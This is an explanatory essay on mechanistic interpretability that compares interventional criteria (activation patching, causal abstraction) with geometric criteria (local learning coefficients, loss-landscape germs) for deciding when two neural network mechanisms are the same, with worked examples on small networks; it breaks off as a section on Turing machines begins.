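# Interventional and geometric criteria for the identity of neural network mechanisms

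## The two criteria and the ideas they rest on

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training. Someone with a trained network can record its outputs and read every number, but neither explains how the network gets from an input to an output. That internal process is the network's mechanism, and the field that studies it is called mechanistic interpretability. A basic question in the field is what makes two mechanisms the same. The question matters for safety because several different mechanisms can produce good behaviour in testing. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that two networks with equally low error on their training data can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm each learned in training.

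Researchers in causal interpretability change values inside a running network and observe how the output changes. Researchers in singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, study how quickly a network's error grows as its parameters move away from their trained values. Each method suggests a criterion for when two mechanisms are the same. Under the interventional criterion, they are the same if matching internal changes have matching effects. Under the geometric criterion, they are the same if the error has the same local shape around both networks. Most researchers in both fields never state an identity criterion in these words. They test an algorithm against one network or measure one network's complexity, and the two criteria are reconstructed from those methods.

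### Same answers, different workings

Suppose two waiters, Ann and Ben, add up bills of three items: a starter, a main course and a dessert. Ann adds the starter and the main course, writes down the subtotal, and then adds the dessert. Ben adds the main course and the dessert, writes down that subtotal, and then adds the starter. On a bill of 5, 12 and 4 euros, Ann writes down 17 and Ben writes down 16, but both get a total of 21. Because their totals agree on every bill, Ann and Ben compute the same function (the same map from inputs to outputs), but they do so by different mechanisms.

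Comparing totals can't distinguish their methods, but replacing the slip partway through can. On a second bill of 8, 20 and 6 euros, Ann writes 28 on her slip and Ben writes 26 on his. Suppose they both redo the first bill, but halfway through they use their own slips from the second. Ann adds the 4-euro dessert to 28 and gets 32, while Ben adds the 5-euro starter to 26 and gets 31.

The meaning of "mechanism" is not settled. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of "mechanistic" among people who study language models, two of which refer to a research community. The narrowest technical use concerns causal mechanisms, which are functions that turn some variables of a system (causes) into others (effects), at the level of the network's intermediate values. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, connect this with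 the philosophers' notion of a mechanism as a set of parts and activities that together produce some phenomenon. They add that mechanisms are nested inside other mechanisms, and that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Whether two systems share a mechanism therefore depends on what counts as a part. Hardly any two waiters adding up a bill share a mechanism if every carried digit and pen stroke counts, but all competent waiters do if only the total counts.

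In a neural network, the counterpart of the slip is an activation. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of numbers W, adds a list b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The entries of W and b are the parameters, or weights, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the values that the layers compute for each input. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the outputs are on average over some data, and training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce it. The interventional criterion concerns changes to activations within one run, while the geometric criterion concerns changes to parameters, which affect every run.

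### Swapping activations

Activation patching means overwriting an internal activation in the middle of a run, usually with the value it takes on another input, and observing the output. Researchers do this because, as Levine explains, they may be able to read a concept off an activation even when the network doesn't use the concept there. If overwriting the activation changes the behaviour, that is evidence that the network does use the concept. Ablation, a blunter method, removes a component's output, for example by setting it to zero. An interchange intervention is activation patching in which the inserted value is one the network itself produces on a second input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, call the input of the main run the base and the input that supplies the inserted value the source. Swapping the waiters' slips was an interchange intervention with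 the first bill as base and the second as source.

The output of a patched run is a test result only if some algorithm predicts what it should be. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with hierarchical equality, a small task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The right answer is True if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, Y1 for whether the left pair matches and Y2 for whether the right pair matches. It returns True if Y1 equals Y2. If the base input is a pair of pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, Y1 is True, Y2 is False, and the answer is False. In any source input whose right pair is two triangles, Y2 is True. Replacing the base's Y2 with the source's makes the algorithm return True. If some group of neurons in a network has the same role as Y2, then patching that group from source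 to base should also change the network's answer to True.

An alignment map specifies which neurons correspond to which variables of an algorithm. As Geiger and colleagues define it, the map divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm plus a leftover group that corresponds to nothing, and it includes a rule for translating each group's activations into values of the matching variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

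Networks seldom represent a concept in a distinct group of neurons, so the framework also covers distributed interchange interventions, in which the researcher re-expresses the activations in new coordinates (after a rotation, for example), swaps a value there, and converts back. Because real networks rarely fit an algorithm perfectly, the framework also includes a graded score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, the interventions change nothing and the score reduces to ordinary accuracy, the share of inputs on which the two outputs agree.

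### The interventional criterion

The ideas above relate a network to an algorithm, but they extend easily to a relation between two networks. Suppose networks N and M compute the same function on a set of inputs, and we choose units in N and pair each with a unit in M. A unit may be a neuron, a group of neurons or a direction in activation space. Under the interventional criterion, N and M have the same mechanism if patching the source value into the base run gives the same output in both networks, for every base and source in the set and every matched unit or collection of units.

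The pairing usually comes from a shared algorithm. If one algorithm is a causal abstraction of both N and M, then units that stand for the same variable form a pair, and the patched outputs agree because each agrees with the algorithm's. N might compute Y2 by comparing the shapes' corners and M by looking it up in a table, but the criterion would still count their mechanisms as the same at the level of Y1 and Y2. At the coarsest level, an algorithm with no intermediate variables abstracts every network that computes the function. Ann and Ben have the same mechanism at that level, but different mechanisms once the slip counts as a unit.

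Sun and Toneva (2026) are among the few who state a criterion for two networks, in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They call two high-level algorithms equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and they define implementation relative to a class of alignments and a chosen level of abstraction. They argue that a notion without such a level gives pathological results.

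Their practical test can be run without knowing the algorithm. It generates variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the behaviour, then checks whether one network's variants can be distinguished from the other network by the similarity of their activations. Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers form a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same solution scored high against each other. Different sorting solutions averaged 0.43 against one another, which suggests that sameness of mechanism comes in degrees. Sorting solutions averaged 0.01 against counting solutions. But the final comparison uses similarity of activations rather than matched interventions, so a high score is indirect evidence for the interventional relation.

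A verdict under the interventional criterion is always relative to four choices.

The units come first, for the reason the waiters gave. Two networks may match layer by layer and fail to match neuron by neuron.

The comparison also depends on which values are inserted. An activation may never be zero in ordinary operation, so two networks that respond identically to every ordinary value can still respond differently to zero. Interchange interventions avoid part of this problem because each inserted value occurs on some real input. However, combining a source value in one place with base values everywhere else may still create a state that no input produces.

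The class of alignment maps is the most important of these choices and the least visible. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain that causal abstraction, as researchers now practise it, is a claim that there is some map in an agreed class that makes the patched outputs match. A bigger class makes the claim easier to satisfy, and with arbitrary nonlinear invertible maps any network matches any algorithm. Restricting the class to linear maps reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but feeds into nothing, so the model's outputs don't change. A linear map can define a new axis halfway between this inert neuron and the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Patching along that axis makes a difference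 in gender change the verb, so the test wrongly indicates that the model derives "is" or "are" from the subject's gender. They also found such features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using a class of linear maps only slightly larger than the rotations. Passing an interchange test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account, and the choice of map can make two networks appear the same.

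Finally, researchers usually run these tests on a narrow family of inputs, such as sentences from one template. Two networks that match on those inputs may still differ on other text.

### The loss gap and the volume of good parameters

The geometric criterion starts from the trained parameters, w\*, and the question of what happens to the loss nearby. Write K(w) for the loss gap: how much worse the parameters w do than w\*, on average over a data distribution. K is zero at w\* and, if w\* is a local minimum, nowhere negative in its neighbourhood. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure the shape of K by volume. Fix a small ball around w\* and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in it whose loss gap is below ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume obeys the law

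V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that many parameters near w\* do almost as well as w\* itself. Lau and colleagues also give a reading in terms of information. When ε is already small and m is 1, halving it costs about λ further bits of precision in specifying the parameters.

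The simplest case is K(u,v) = u² + v². The parameters with K below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ is 1. In general, if the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ is d/2, so the LLC is half the parameter count.

Another example is a model that multiplies its input by u + v, where the right output is always zero and the inputs have an average square of 1. The model is perfect at the trained parameters u = v = 0, and the loss gap is K(u,v) = (u+v)². The parameters with K below ε are those where u + v lies between −√ε and √ε. They form a diagonal strip of width √(2ε). Inside a ball of fixed radius r, the strip is about 2r long, so its area is close to 2r√(2ε). This area shrinks as ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2 and m is 1, although the model has two parameters. Making ε a hundred times smaller cuts the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. This is because, in the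 coordinates s = u + v and t = v, the loss gap is s², which doesn't depend on t. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) uses the same expression to make the point that a duplicated parameter amounts to one quadratic coordinate plus one that doesn't affect the loss.

In the 2024 AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, gives a rule of thumb for such cases, which is to count the squared terms and divide by two. He calls the free directions degeneracy, meaning ways to vary the parameters without changing what the network computes, and says that different kinds of solution have different kinds of degeneracy. This intuition makes the LLC a candidate for telling mechanisms apart.

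Singular learning theory exists because the rule of thumb has limits. A singularity here is a point of lowest loss around which the loss does not rise quadratically in every direction. The duplicated parameter is a mild example. Levine works out a more severe one, K(a,b) = a²b², where the perfect parameters form two crossing lines. The region where K is below ε surrounds these lines and has an area of order ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ is again 1/2, but m is 2. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, a direction in which it rises as a fourth power contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2. Lžičař's example, u² + s⁴, therefore has an LLC of 3/4.

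Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space of a million dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. They start at the trained parameters and take a long series of small steps, each combining a move downhill on a small batch of data, a pull back towards w\*, and random noise. They then subtract the loss at w\* from the average loss of the parameters visited, and multiply the difference by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. In the model with K = (u+v)², for example, this difference averages (log n)/(2n) at the sampling temperature they prescribe, provided the pull is too weak to matter. Multiplying by n/log n gives 1/2, which is the correct λ. The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, where the true value is known from theory. No true value is available for an ordinary image network, and Lau and colleagues recommend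 comparing estimates only between models in a shared setting. Because the estimate also depends on the strength of the pull, "equal LLC" in practice means equal estimates under the same sampler settings. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull leaves the underlying coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions.

### Three strengths of the geometric criterion

"The same local shape" can mean several things. In the weakest sense, it means that the two networks have equal LLCs. The LLC is a single number for a whole network, and networks with unrelated mechanisms can have the same LLC by coincidence.

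A much stricter reading compares germs. The germ of K at w\* is the function K restricted to an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of w\*, so it describes only the local shape. Two germs count as equal if an analytic change of coordinates (one given by convergent power series in both directions) turns one loss gap into the other. If the networks have different numbers of parameters, one can first add dead coordinates to the smaller network. Lau and colleagues show that a smooth invertible change of coordinates alters the volume V(ε) by no more than a bounded factor. This leaves the exponent unchanged, so equal germs have equal LLCs.

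The converse fails. With three parameters u, v and w, the functions K = u² + v², which does not depend on w, and K = u² + v⁴ + w⁴ both have λ = 1 and m = 1. But the perfect parameters form a line for the first function and a single point for the second, and no change of coordinates can turn a line into a point.

Two models can have equal germs and still differ in what most people would call mechanism. Suppose models A and B each have parameters u and v, and the correct output is zero on all three possible inputs. On inputs 1, 2 and 3, A outputs u, u and v, while B outputs u, v and v. With squared error, A's loss gap is (2u² + v²)/3 and B's is (u² + 2v²)/3, so swapping u and v turns one into the other. But A uses the same rule for inputs 1 and 2, while B uses the same rule for inputs 2 and 3. The loss gap doesn't show this difference because it averages over inputs.

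One can recover it by taking many measurements at each of the nearby low-loss parameters, averaging each measurement over those parameters, and requiring all the averages to agree between the two networks. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) describes a measurement that would distinguish A from B. It records how the losses on two inputs vary together as the parameters vary within the low-loss region, and treats a positive correlation as evidence that the network processes the two inputs alike. The losses on inputs 1 and 2 rise and fall together in A but are independent in B, where the loss on input 2 rises and falls with the loss on input 3. Refined LLCs, which concern one component or one part of the data, and susceptibilities, which record how an average responds to a small change in the data, extend the same idea to the parts of a language model.

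Averages of this kind are convenient when they use measurements such as the loss on input 1, which can be compared across networks without an alignment map. If the measurements concern internal components, someone has to decide which component of one network corresponds to which component of the other, a choice much like the one the interventional criterion requires. The result also depends on which measurements are included, and a short list may miss the difference that matters.

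### What the geometry depends on

The invariance that Lau and colleagues prove covers only smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. A different parametrisation of the same functions can have a different geometry. They illustrate this with a model that blends a simple function and a random lookup table using a single parameter w between 0 and 1. Its output is w⁸ times the simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times the table. The LLC is 1/2 at the simple function but only 1/16 at the random table, because near w = 0 changing w barely changes the output. The table is therefore less complex by the LLC, which reflects how the designer parametrised the model. Lau and colleagues accordingly describe the LLC as a measure of the complexity of a particular model, not of a task.

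Lžičař makes the dependence precise for networks that give the same predictions. He takes addition modulo p, fixes the probabilities that the model assigns to every answer, and counts the independent ways in which small changes can alter those probabilities. If the model is a lookup table whose entries can change one at a time, the count is p²(p−1), or 100 for p = 5. If the model applies one shared rule, so that any change affects all inputs together, the count is p−1, or 4 for p = 5. The LLC is half the count in both cases.

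The geometric criterion separates two mechanisms with identical outputs, but its counts depend on which parameter changes are permitted. Lžičař trained an ordinary network on the task and found both numbers in the same trained weights. He counted 100 when every parameter could move freely and 4 when he allowed only changes that respect the shared rule. Randomly initialised networks gave the same two counts, so the numbers did not measure anything that training had built. A geometric comparison therefore has to specify the permitted changes first, just as an interventional comparison has to specify its units and maps.

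The LLC also depends on the data distribution. A parameter that affects only how the network handles French changes the loss only if the data contain French, so the same network can have a lower LLC on English text than on mixed English and French text.

The remaining choice is which loss to use. Much work on the LLC uses the training loss, but this is an awkward choice for questions of mechanism, as Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Unless a network is already as good as possible on its data, other parameters nearby can have the same average loss and compute a different function. For example, suppose an image classifier gets one picture in a thousand wrong. A parameter change that corrects one of these mistakes and introduces an equally bad one elsewhere leaves the average loss the same, although the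 network now computes a different function. In addition, the LLC is well defined only at a local minimum, and developers routinely stop training before reaching one.

Their remedy is the behavioural loss, which is the average squared difference between the outputs of the original network and the altered one on the same data. The original parameters have zero loss by construction, so they are always at a minimum, however early training stopped. Any other parameters with zero loss give the same outputs on every input in the dataset. This suits the identity question, which is about different ways of computing the same function. The behavioural loss is a stricter standard than the training loss, so its LLC is never lower. For language models, which output probabilities, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the squared difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of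 how far one probability distribution is from another. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) makes the same substitution to study networks far from any minimum, and Lžičař's loss gap also measures divergence from a fixed set of predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that ε should go all the way to zero, because a network after finite training is a core algorithm plus noise, and two networks with the same core may differ in the noise. They propose measuring the exponent at a chosen ε instead. For the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a tiny c, the exponent is close to 1/4 at moderate ε, where the fourth power dominates, and moves to 1/2 only as ε becomes small enough for the quadratic term to matter. They leave open how to choose ε, but suggest that it should suit the question, for instance by matching the spread between training runs that differ only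 in random seed.

No choice of ε removes the dependence on data. Zero behavioural loss means identical outputs on the collected dataset, so a parameter change that alters the network's outputs only on other inputs still has zero loss.

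## Four small networks solved by hand

For a network with four parameters or fewer, both criteria can be calculated exactly by hand, without sampling the loss or searching for an alignment map. The four pairs of networks below are worked examples, not published results. The training inputs have an average square of 1, and the error is the squared difference between output and target. If a network computes wx and the target is vx, its average error is therefore (w − v)². All the trained networks fit their targets perfectly, so the loss gap K equals the average error. In most of these cases, Murfet's rule gives λ as half the number of squared terms.

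### One unit or two halves

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units have activations a₁x and a₂x, and the output is b₁ times the first plus b₂ times the second. The network therefore computes f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. The target is x itself. Two of the many perfect solutions are:

- the solo network, a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 0), in which unit 1 carries x to the output and unit 2 does nothing;
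- the split network, a = (1, 1) and b = (1/2, 1/2), in which both units carry x and the output takes half of each.

The loss gap is K = s², where s = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1. The function s can serve as a coordinate near any point where at least one of its partial derivatives is nonzero. Its partial derivatives with respect to a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ are b₁, b₂, a₁ and a₂, which equal (1, 0, 1, 0) at the solo network and (1/2, 1/2, 1, 1) at the split network. So near both points K is s², with three further coordinates that K does not depend on. Both networks have λ = 1/2, and their germs are equal.

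Interventions on single units do distinguish the solo network from the split network. Setting unit 1 to zero makes the solo network output 0 and the split network output x/2. Interchange interventions also distinguish them. With x as the base input and x′ as the source, patching unit 1 changes the solo network's output to x′ and the split network's to (x + x′)/2. The networks differ however their units are paired, because patching either unit of the split network gives (x + x′)/2, and patching a single unit of the solo network never does.

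The difference disappears if the alignment map is allowed to mix the units. Let Q be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Q turns the solo network's activations (x, 0) into the split network's, (x, x). Multiplying the output weights by the inverse of Q, which is Q/2, keeps the output unchanged and turns the solo network's weights (1, 0) into the split network's, (1/2, 1/2).

The corresponding intervention on the split network replaces the half-sum of its activations, (h₁ + h₂)/2, and leaves the half-difference, (h₁ − h₂)/2, unchanged. On the base input these are x and 0, the same as the activations of the solo network. Replacing the half-sum with its source value x′ and converting back gives the activations (x′, x′), so the output is x′, as in the solo network. Changing the half-difference has no effect on the output, and neither does changing unit 2 of the solo network. Setting these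 values to constants works the same way, so under this change of coordinates every intervention on the hidden layer has matching effects in the two networks.

Researchers use maps of this kind. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, which keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and uses gradient descent to look for a rotation of the activations that aligns them. Q is √2 times an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), and stretching an axis doesn't affect swapping values along it, so the two networks also match under a map in this narrower class. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, treat much of ordinary unit-by-unit patching as the special case in which the map leaves the activations unchanged.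 Whether the solo and split networks have the same mechanism depends on whether only that special case is allowed.

On every real input, the split network's two units have equal activations. Patching one of them produces a state such as (x′, x), which no input produces unless x′ = x. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates one at a time must eventually produce a state outside the natural set of activations, unless that set is a box aligned with the axes. The split network's natural activations form a diagonal line. Swapping the half-sum keeps the state on that line, but swapping a single unit almost always moves it off. The two networks therefore differ only when the split network is in an artificial state, which is a reason not to insist on the difference. But Grant and colleagues also stress that the harm in such states depends on the claim being tested. Testing whether a network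 would survive damage to unit 1 requires putting it in the damaged state, where the split network keeps half its output and the solo network loses all of it.

Geiger and colleagues call two causal models bijective translations of each other if an invertible map, such as Q, turns one into the other. Such models count as equivalent descriptions of one causal setup. The map also translates interventions, although a simple intervention on one model can correspond to an odd one on the other. For example, zeroing unit 1 of the split network corresponds to halving unit 1 of the solo network and setting its unit 2 to −x/2.

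### The hidden-basis symmetry and noise

Any invertible matrix would work in place of Q. In a linear network, multiplying the hidden activations by such a matrix and the output weights by its inverse never changes the function. This hidden-basis symmetry holds at all parameters, so it maps the loss landscape onto itself and takes the germ at one solution to the germ at another. A geometric comparison that ignores changes of coordinates therefore cannot distinguish two networks that differ only by this symmetry. In the small network above, all perfect solutions differ only by this symmetry. Given any a and b with a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1, the matrix with rows (b₁, b₂) and (−a₂, a₁) turns them into the solo network.

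In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyse this freedom in two-layer linear networks of any size. They derive formulas for all perfect solutions and show that the hidden activations can be almost anything. In one simulation, they chose a perfect solution whose hidden activations form the outline of an elephant. They conclude that comparing two networks' activations gives only weak evidence of whether their functions are similar.

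Braun and colleagues then ask how noise affects these solutions. Noise on the inputs increases the loss by an amount that depends only on the end-to-end map from input to output, so the increase is the same for all solutions that share that map. With suitably scaled noise on the weights, the increase instead grows with the total squared size of the hidden activations plus that of the output weights. They prove that the solutions with the lowest loss under weight noise have hidden activations that are unique up to a rotation or reflection. In those solutions, the task alone determines how similar the activations for any two inputs are. Pressure towards robust weights could therefore explain why separately trained networks often develop similar representations.

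The solo and split networks have equal germs but differ in their sensitivity to noise. If we add independent noise of variance σ² to each of the four weights, the average loss becomes σ²(|a|² + |b|²) + 2σ⁴, where |a|² = a₁² + a₂² and |b|² = b₁² + b₂². For small noise, this is about 2σ² for the solo network and 2.5σ² for the split one. The germ does not determine noise sensitivity, which is geometric, because germs are compared up to a change of coordinates. Such a change may stretch some directions and shrink others, while the noise has a fixed size in the original weights.

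However, a higher cost is not a reliable sign of splitting. If all four weights are 1/√2, each unit again contributes half the output and zeroing unit 1 again leaves x/2, but the cost returns to 2σ², the lowest possible for this function. The original split network has a higher cost because its input weights are larger than its output weights.

Braun and colleagues also tested a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. One way they enlarged it was to duplicate hidden units and halve the outgoing weights, the same change that turns the solo network into the split network. The function stayed exactly the same, but the enlarged networks lost accuracy faster than the original when noise was added to the weights. Duplication did less harm than the other enlargements they tried, and they attribute this to the noise averaging out across copies.

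### The same pair with nonlinear units

The germs are equal only because the hidden units are linear. Suppose instead that the hidden activations are tanh(a₁x) and tanh(a₂x), where tanh is an S-shaped function, and the target is tanh(x). The solo and split settings still fit perfectly, but mixing the units with Q is no longer a symmetry of the parameters, because the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanh values.

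In *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) works out which parameters of such networks compute the same function. If no unit is redundant, two parameter settings compute the same function only if they differ by exchanging units or flipping the sign of all of a unit's weights. A network with a redundant unit has many more equivalent parameter settings, and Farrugia-Roberts proves that they form one connected set. The solo network has a dead unit and the split network has a duplicate, so a path joins them along which the function never changes. Along this path, a₂ first rises from 0 to 1 while b₂ stays at 0, and then half of the output weight moves from unit 1 to unit 2.

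The LLC does change along this path. Near the solo network, write a₁ = 1 + q and b₁ = 1 + p. For small changes the error is approximately

p · tanh(x) + q · x · tanh′(x) + a₂b₂ · x,

where tanh′ is the slope of tanh. If the inputs take enough different values, these three functions of x cannot cancel one another, and K behaves like p² + q² + (a₂b₂)². Each of the three terms contributes 1/2, so λ is 3/2. Near the split network, raising a₁ and lowering a₂ by the same small amount u cancels to first order and leaves an error of order u². The loss then behaves like p² + q² + u⁴, where p and q now stand for the changes in the total output weight and in the weighted average of the input weights. The fourth-power term contributes only 1/4, and λ is 5/4.

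*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a general formula that agrees with these values. For this network, the formula bounds λ above by 3/2 at the solo setting and by 5/4 at the corner of the path, where unit 2 shares unit 1's input weight but still has no output weight.

The interventional result is unchanged. The hidden activations are (tanh x, 0) in one network and (tanh x, tanh x) in the other, the output is still a weighted sum of them, and the half-sum and half-difference still match every intervention. The tanh networks are therefore the same under a linear alignment map but different under the LLC. The results differ because the LLC also reflects the input weights, which act before the tanh, while interventions on the hidden activations affect only what happens after it.

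### A zero before or after the hidden unit

The next network has one input x, one hidden unit and two outputs. The hidden activation is ax, and the outputs are b₁ax and b₂ax. Both targets are zero, so the loss gap is K = a²(b₁² + b₂²), which is zero if a = 0 or if b₁ = b₂ = 0. We call the network with a = 0 and b = (1, 0) blocked at the input, and the network with a = 1 and b = (0, 0) blocked at the output.

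Near the network blocked at the input, b has a length close to 1, so s = a|b| can serve as a coordinate. Then K = s² and λ = 1/2. Near the network blocked at the output, a is close to 1, so ab₁ and ab₂ can serve as two coordinates whose squares add up to K. Then λ = 1. One weight has to stay near zero in the first network and two in the second. Lau and colleagues did not expect the LLC to differ much among the perfect solutions of a deep linear network, but said they were not certain. In this family, the gap grows without limit as outputs are added, and with a thousand outputs the values would be 1/2 and 500.

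Interchange interventions cannot distinguish the network blocked at the input from the one blocked at the output. In the first, the hidden unit is 0 on every input, so a swap replaces 0 with 0. In the second, a swap replaces x with x′, but the output weights are zero, so the output does not change. Ablating the hidden unit to zero also leaves the output of both networks unchanged. Only setting the hidden unit to a nonzero constant c distinguishes them, giving outputs of (c, 0) for the network blocked at the input and (0, 0) for the one blocked at the output.

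It is debatable whether this intervention should count, because the hidden unit is always 0 in the network blocked at the input. Grant and colleagues call part of a network a "hidden pathway" if it is inactive on natural activations but becomes active, and affects behaviour, under an intervention. They build a small classifier that gives class-A inputs a positive score and class-B inputs a score of zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B activation raises the score above zero, as a researcher looking for the "class A direction" would hope. For one of the two class-B inputs, however, the entire score comes from a unit that no natural input of either class activates. They consider it unclear what researchers can learn from such an experiment about the network's natural mechanism. They also checked three common intervention methods on trained networks and found that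 all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

On the other hand, the connection from the hidden unit to the first output exists, and it would begin to affect the output if further training moved a away from zero. Setting the hidden unit to the constant c reveals this unused connection, but the LLC does not, as a third solution with a = 0 and b = (0, 0) shows. Setting its hidden unit to c gives (0, 0), the same as in the network blocked at the output, but its λ is 1/2, the same as in the network blocked at the input. For fixed b, K is below ε when a lies within √ε/|b| of zero. The average of 1/|b| over a small disc is finite, so the volume of the region where K is below ε shrinks in proportion to √ε. The germ of this third network differs from both of the others because its perfect parameters form a plane with a line crossing it, whereas they form only a plane near the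 network blocked at the input and only a line near the one blocked at the output.

### One weight written two ways

The next network has a single weight, f(x) = wx, and a target of zero, so its trained weight is w = 0. One implementation stores the weight directly, as w = θ, and another stores its cube root, so that w = θ³. At θ = 0, both networks multiply every input by zero. Their activations are therefore identical, and so are the results of any swap, ablation or inserted constant.

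The loss gap K is θ² in the direct version and θ⁶ in the cubed version. K is below ε when θ is within ε^(1/2) of zero in the direct version and within ε^(1/6) in the cubed one, so λ is 1/2 and 1/6 respectively. If ε is one in a million, θ must be within 0.001 of zero in the direct version but only within 0.1 in the cubed one.

The invariance that Lau and colleagues prove doesn't apply here, because cubing has slope 3θ², which is zero at θ = 0, so its inverse is not smooth there. Cubing causes this problem only at θ = 0. If the target were x, the trained parameter would be θ = 1, where cubing has slope 3, and λ would be 1/2 in both versions. For a trained weight of 0.001, λ is also exactly 1/2 in both versions, but in the cubed version it appears to be 1/6 as long as ε is well above one in a million.

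*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) makes a related point about functions, arguing that a designer can build a model in which complicated functions have lower learning coefficients than simple ones. Murfet agreed that such models exist but replied that the LLC was never meant to be a model-free measure. The cubed weight takes the objection further, because both the function and the whole process from input to output are the same.

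A defender of the geometric criterion can restrict it to networks with the same parametrisation, which rules out comparing θ with θ³. But the criterion then can't compare two networks of different design, or programs in two different encodings. Lau and colleagues suggest that the parameters of realistic networks behave more like source code than like tuning constants, and that the LLC might then be partly independent of the model. They offer this as a direction for research, without a proof.

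### An input that is always zero

The last network has two inputs and computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The target is x₁, and x₂ is zero on every training input. The loss gap is K = (w₁ − 1)², which doesn't involve w₂. Shifting w₂ by 10 therefore turns the germ of K at the weights (1, 0) into the germ at (1, 10) without altering anything else, and λ is 1/2 for both.

The internal activations here are the two products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. On training inputs they are x₁ and 0 in both networks, so every interchange intervention between training inputs gives the same result. Setting the second product to a constant c, which separated the two blocked networks, gives x₁ + c in both of these networks because the constant replaces w₂x₂ and removes the effect of w₂. The outputs differ only when x₂ itself changes. With x₂ = 1, they are x₁ and x₁ + 10. Both criteria would fail in the same way to detect a harmful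 behaviour that no test input triggers.

Adding noise to the inputs reveals the difference, because it moves them in directions absent from the training data. Independent noise of variance σ² on both inputs increases the expected squared error by σ²(w₁² + w₂²), which is σ² for the weights (1, 0) and 101σ² for (1, 10). Braun and colleagues prove that, for linear networks in general, only the solutions with the smallest end-to-end map minimise this increase. In their digit classifier, changing the weights on unused input directions affected accuracy only when they added noise to the images.

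Better data helps the interchange criterion more than the geometric one. Suppose new data include inputs with nonzero x₂, with an average square of 1 and no correlation with x₁. An interchange comparison now separates the networks, because using the same input as base and source already gives different outputs. Under the training loss, (1, 10) is no longer a minimum, so its LLC is no longer defined. But under the behavioural loss, which measures each network against its own original outputs, the loss gaps are (w₁ − 1)² + w₂² and (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 10)². Both have λ = 1, and the germs are still equal even though the networks now compute different functions on the data. A germ describes only the shape of the loss around a network, so anyone using the geometric criterion with this loss has to check separately that the functions agree.

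### The verdicts

In the table, "agree" means that interchange interventions with training inputs as base and source give the same outputs in both networks.

| Networks compared | Interchange interventions | Intervention that separates them | λ | Germs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo and split, linear units | Differ unit by unit; agree under a linear map | Unit 1 set to zero: 0 and x/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | Equal |
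| Solo and split, tanh units | Differ unit by unit; agree under a linear map | Unit 1 set to zero: 0 and tanh(x)/2 | 3/2 and 5/4 | Different |
| Blocked at the input and blocked at the output | Agree | Hidden unit set to c: (c, 0) and (0, 0) | 1/2 and 1 | Different |
| Weight stored as θ and as θ³, at θ = 0 | Agree | None | 1/2 and 1/6 | Different |
| Weights (1, 0) and (1, 10), with x₂ always 0 in training | Agree | Input x₂ set to 1: x₁ and x₁ + 10 | 1/2 and 1/2 | Equal |

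## Two Turing machines that accept the same strings

The small networks above finish after one or two multiplications, so none of them follows a procedure in the ordinary sense, whereas Turing machines do. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) gives every Turing machine program its own loss landscape, so the geometric criterion applies to two programs that a reader can follow step by step on paper.

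### The keeper and the eraser

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time, and is always in one of a few internal states. Its program is a table with one row for each combination of symbol and state. Each row specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter next, and whether to move one square left, one square right or not at all.

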